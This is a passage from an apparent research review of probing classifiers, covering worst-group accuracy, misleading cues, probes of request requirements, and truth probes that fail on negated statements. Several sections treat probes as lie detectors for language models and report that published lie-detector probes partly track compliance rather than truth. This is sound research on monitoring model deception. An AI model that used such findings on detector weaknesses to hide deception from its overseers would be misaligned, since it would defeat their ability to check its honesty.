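In an earlier study, *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used a probe for the subject's number to improve an LSTM's answers. Just after the subject, they adjusted the network's vectors so that the probe's prediction moved closer to the correct answer. The adjustment had little effect on the network's general ability to predict words, but it raised accuracy on 41 difficult agreement sentences from 78.1 to 85.4 percent. That gain amounts to about three sentences, but accuracy also rose from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on 369 nonsense versions.

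Belinkov contrasts this study's conclusion that probes find features the model uses with the conclusion from amnesic probing that they sometimes find features it doesn't use. The results are compatible, because a model can use a subject's number to choose a verb without using the phrase boundaries encoded in its final layer to predict a word.

### What removal cannot settle

A drop in performance after deletion may come from losing information other than the property. Elazar and colleagues note that a probe may rely on features that accompany the property, such as a word's position in the sentence, in which case deletion removes those features too. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, probes gave some weight to other features even in a set-up designed to favour the intended ones. Restoring the correct labels doesn't rule out the loss of other information,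 because the retrained model may use the labels to compensate for that loss.

The result is also ambiguous when performance doesn't drop. Linear projection removes only information that a linear probe can read, and later layers may rebuild what an earlier one has lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only about 6 to 13 points.

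Replacing a vector instead of deleting part of it can limit the damage. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), a study of image classifiers, found that replacing a layer's state with the state from a matching run without the misleading cue worked better than setting it to zero or projecting out a direction. It also reports worst-group accuracy for its interventions.

For grammatical role, the main risk is that the deleted directions encode animacy. Scoring typical and atypical nouns separately would help detect this. Deleting animacy should mostly harm performance on the typical cases and might improve it on the atypical ones, where animacy is misleading. Deleting information about role should mostly harm performance on the atypical cases, where the model can't infer the role from the words alone.

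## Probes on recent models tested against misleading cues

Grammatical role is convenient to probe because it has only two labels and a well-known lexical cue. Researchers who probe recent models often study less tidy properties, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request calls for a calculation. The misleading cues to these properties are harder to list, but average accuracy can hide a probe's reliance on them in the same way.

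### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group scores lowest, comes from research on training whole networks that don't depend on misleading cues. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a data set called Waterbirds by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. The task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually indicated the answer because most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

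A network trained in the usual way classified 97.3 percent of the test images correctly on average, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group. With a stronger penalty on large weights, average accuracy fell by 1.6 points and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3 percent. When the researchers kept the strong penalty but trained a network to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 percent and average accuracy was 96.6 percent.

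The measure also provides a guarantee. If a new test set contains the same kinds of images in different proportions *q*, then

accuracy on the new set = Σ q(group) × accuracy(group)

This is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the worst of them. The guarantee holds only if the images within each group stay the same.

For grammatical role, the four groups could be animate subjects, animate objects, inanimate subjects and inanimate objects. This division is finer than the one between typical and atypical nouns. A probe that correctly classified 80 percent of inanimate subjects and 20 percent of animate objects would score 50 percent on the atypical nouns if the two groups were equally large, but its worst-group accuracy would be at most 20 percent.

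### Requests with deceptive wording

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained three linear probes to predict what a request requires before the model starts to answer. The probes predict whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether carrying it out changes something, as booking a flight does. The researchers trained each probe on 1,600 requests, using the vector at the last prompt token. Joint accuracy is the share of requests for which all three predictions are right.

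The main test had 920 requests, and a separate set had 220 whose wording suggested the wrong answer to one of the questions. For example, one request contained the statement that a report titled "Current Stock" listed 44 cables, followed by the question of how many cables it listed. The title suggests that answering requires checking live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. GPT-5 wrote the candidates, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without seeing the intended labels. The researchers fixed the set before testing any probes on it, so the probes' errors didn't affect which requests they chose.

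These are the joint accuracies, in percent, for probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and for three baselines that see only the text:

| Classifier | Main test | Deceptive requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on Llama 3.1 | 94.0 | 60.5 |
| Word counts | 83.3 | 38.6 |
| Words and short strings of characters | 86.0 | 35.9 |
| Sentence vectors from a smaller model | 84.1 | 37.3 |

Deceptive wording cut the probes' joint accuracy by a third, so the main test overstated how well they identify what a request requires. But their lead over the word counts grew from 10.8 to 21.8 points. With 220 requests, that lead has a margin of error of about 9 points if one treats the two scores as independent. A probe that detected only which words were present should have lost about as much accuracy as the word counts did, so these probes were almost certainly using more than that. Probes on three other models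 gave similar results.

The probes' lead over the word counts doubled on the deceptive requests partly because the word counts were wrong on only 16.7 percent of requests in the main test, which left little room for a lead there. The probes' error rate was 64 percent lower than the word counts' on the main test and 36 percent lower on the deceptive requests, so by that measure their advantage shrank but remained large.

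The joint score also hides a big difference between the three questions. The probe for whether something would change scored 99.2 percent on the main test and 97.3 percent on requests designed to mislead about that question. The probes for outside information and processing both scored 97.3 percent on the main test, but on requests designed to mislead about their respective questions, accuracy fell to 72.7 percent for outside information and 67.1 percent for processing.

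Misleading cues may not explain the whole drop, because the deceptive requests were probably unusual in other ways too. The probes were right on the targeted question for 79.1 percent of these requests, but right on all three questions for only 60.5 percent. So on about 41 of the 220 requests, they got the targeted question right and at least one other wrong. On the main test, they made a mistake of any kind on only 55 of 920 requests.

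### Truth and negation

Probes for truth attract interest because a reliable one might serve as a lie detector. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, using true and false statements about topics such as animals and cities. On scientific facts, a topic left out of training, the probes were right 81 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time. After the researchers added the scientific facts in their original form and some negated statements about companies to the training set, accuracy on the negated facts was still 53 to 60 percent.

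About half of the negated statements were true, so the first probes did worse than guessing. This may be because they detected whether a statement's words belonged together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do, so such a probe would label both the plain statement and its negation as true, although the negation is false. Negated statements are atypical cases for such a probe because their truth is the opposite of what the other words suggest.

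A little algebra shows why a probe trained on plain statements can fail in this way. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the vector holds one signal equal to *t*, for truth, and another equal to *t* × *p*, for whether the words belong together. A linear probe gives these signals weights *a* and *b*:

score = a × t + b × t × p

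In a training set of plain statements, *p* is always 1 and the two signals are identical, so the data don't determine how to divide the weight between them. On negated statements the score is (a − b) × t. If *b* is larger than *a*, the probe misclassifies every negated statement.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found one direction that separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and another that also separates plain statements but reverses for negated ones. A classifier built on this finding distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

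That analysis covered a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and measured the probability that a probe scored a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scored every false statement above every true one. On new plain statements, the score was nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, it was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. Testing only plain statements would have missed this change, because their scores barely varied from layer 4 onwards.

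The researchers also measured how much of the truth-related variation lay along each of the two directions. At layer 7, the direction that reverses for negated statements accounted for about 38 percent and the shared one for about 10 percent. At layer 12, the layer analysed in the 2024 study, each accounted for about 33 percent, and in the middle layers the shared direction became dominant. Poulis and colleagues concluded that the earlier study had analysed a layer partway through this transition.

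The shared direction doesn't seem to exist in every model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) disputed Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and proposed that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. It compared Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found more consistent directions in the more capable ones.

A related test in *How High Is 0.6?* also suggests that the model matters. Probes were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth of each statement, and a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0 percent. Published probes scored 7 percent on a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent on a 70-billion-parameter one. Although 55 percent is close to chance, it is far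 above the wording-only score, which shows that something in the larger model's vectors was counteracting the misleading cue, though not strongly enough to give reliable answers.

None of these failures shows that the information is missing. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that probes could decode the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model tested, including several base models that answered questions about those statements poorly. A base model hasn't yet had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

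A probe that handles negation can still fail on other kinds of statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two listed cities were in a given country. It scored 0.57, close to chance, on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on five-city lists scored 0.82.

### New backgrounds and whitened vectors

*Probing the Probes* adapted worst-group accuracy to photographs. Its probes detected 148 kinds of object from the vectors of an image-recognition network. Photographs of horses usually also show pasture, so a probe for horses can score well by detecting grass. To test this, the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones that did not contain the object, and called accuracy on these images "hard accuracy". The standard probe scored 82.9 percent on the original images and 55.1 percent on the altered ones, where guessing would score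 50.

The ranking of the probes changed too. The design trained with outlines marking the object in each training image had the lowest normal accuracy of the five main designs, at 63.3 percent, but the highest hard accuracy, at 59.0 percent. A researcher who chose a probe by normal accuracy would have rejected it.

Some of the drop may occur because an object pasted into a random scene looks artificial. A further experiment avoided this problem by using only real photographs. The researchers collected images without a horse that a horse probe had classified as having one, then trained a second probe to detect images like these. They did the same for each of the other objects. The new probes were trained without any images of the object itself, yet their accuracy at detecting it in ordinary test images averaged 74 percent, compared with 81 percent for the standard probes. Features that merely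 accompany an object were therefore enough to achieve most of the standard probes' improvement over guessing.

Researchers can sometimes make a probe less dependent on a cue without knowing what the cue is. Training usually penalises large weights, so the probe tends to rely on whichever signal varies most. Suppose the background contributes 5 or −5 to a vector and the bird contributes 1 or −1. To change the probe's score by 1, the background needs a weight of 0.2, while the bird needs a weight of 1. If the penalty is the square of the weight, it is 0.04 for the background and 1 for the bird. Whitening removes the background's advantage by transforming the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated.

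Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tested whitening on three benchmarks. It raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds. It also significantly improved results on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a misleading cue to hair colour. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The misleading cue there is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies contradictions.

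Whitening helps only if the misleading cue is among the signals that vary most. On MultiNLI, it made the probe rely less on such signals, but worst-group accuracy stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple signal of this kind, and that a probe may need them to judge some sentences correctly. Grammatical role could pose the same difficulty, because animacy is a useful cue for most nouns and may not vary more than the role itself.

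### Atypical cases and changed populations

A drop in accuracy on atypical cases means something different from a drop on a new population. Atypical cases belong to the same population as typical ones, and ordinary text contains both. A new population can differ in many other ways, including its topics, its language and how people labelled it.

Suppose a probe gets 95 percent of typical nouns and 50 percent of atypical nouns right. In text where 87 percent of nouns are typical, it scores 89 percent. In a new collection where only 40 percent are typical, the same group accuracies predict a score of

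0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × 50 = 68 percent

If the probe scores 68 percent, the different mix of cases is enough to explain the drop. If it scores 55 percent, the other 13 points must come from changes within the groups, such as unfamiliar words or annotators who followed different rules. Without separate scores for typical and atypical nouns, a researcher can't tell these explanations apart.

A study of language learners provides a clear example of a changed population. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, probed seven models for the proficiency of people who had written essays in a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays from nine collections in seven languages, graded on a European scale that runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They measured agreement between the probe and the official grade as

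agreement = 1 − (average squared error, in levels) / (average squared error expected by chance)

A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The mean score across all the probes was 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same nine collections. It fell to 0.379 when the researchers left one collection out of training and tested the probes on it.

The probes' lead over a simple baseline fell even more sharply, from 0.141 to 0.043. The baseline used only essay length and average sentence and word length. With the deceptive requests, by contrast, the probes' lead grew. Most of what the vectors had added to these length measures did not carry over to new collections.

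One likely reason is that the collection an essay comes from is a cue to its level. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays were above level B1, while only 1 of the 488 essays in one English collection was below it. A probe that detected the language or the topic could therefore rule out several levels without measuring the quality of the writing, but this would not help it on a collection it had never seen.

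Agreement may also have fallen because the collections were graded in different ways. Some collections averaged the grades of three raters, one converted rankings by 37 judges into levels, and another used the level of the course the learner was attending. Even a probe that tracked proficiency perfectly would disagree with some of these grades.

The range of levels also affects the agreement score. If predictions are spread in the same way as the official grades, the squared error expected by chance is about 2.4 for all the essays together but only 0.65 for the Italian ones. A probe with an average squared error of 0.4 on both would score 0.83 on the full set and 0.38 on the Italian essays. But the narrower range can't explain why the probes' lead over the baseline shrank, because if both had made the same errors as before, dividing those errors by a smaller chance error would have increased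 the lead. The smaller lead is therefore better evidence than the fall in agreement that the probes had relied on features of particular collections. The vectors could still encode proficiency in a form that differs between languages.

The other tests fall between these two kinds of change. Waterbirds on land were rare in training but present, so accuracy on them does test atypical cases. The training sets of the first truth probes contained no negated statements. The deceptive requests and altered photographs reversed or removed a particular cue but also introduced unusual material.

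### When nobody knows the cue

Worst-group accuracy depends on how researchers define the groups. Sagawa and colleagues defined theirs using prior knowledge of each misleading cue. On MultiNLI, they grouped sentences by whether they contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A network could do well in all of those groups and still rely on another misleading cue. Scores from studies that used different groups therefore aren't directly comparable.

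Adding cues soon produces too many groups. With two labels and ten yes-or-no cues, there are 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 groups, more than many probing test sets have examples. Dividing a group also can't raise the worst group's score, because at least one part must score no higher than the whole. A very low worst-group score may therefore reflect the number of groups as much as the probe.

Researchers can look for unknown cues by examining what a probe responds to. *Probing the Probes* used maps that show which parts of an image raise a probe's score. Its probes for buildings often responded to the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene. The researchers could then have grouped images by whether they showed sky. Leaving out a whole collection, as in the proficiency study, can also show that a probe relies on an unknown cue, but it doesn't identify the cue.

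Several rounds of testing can miss a misleading cue. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) re-examined published probes for truth and lying, most of which scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on a scale where chance is 0.5. It then used test sets that separated truth from properties that often accompany it. Several probes still did well when truth was separated from how likely the text was. But when truth was separated from compliance, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, which suggests that they had partly been detecting compliance.

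The problem may have no complete solution for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that nearly coincide with truth in any labelled data set, such as being commonly believed, being easy to verify online and being accepted by scientists. Researchers can use common misconceptions to test whether a probe detects truth or popular belief. But they can only label statements whose truth they already know, so they can't build a test group of true statements that nobody has yet established. A probe that detects what experts accept would therefore pass every test they could build but fail on questions that experts haven't settled, which are the ones where researchers most need a probe.
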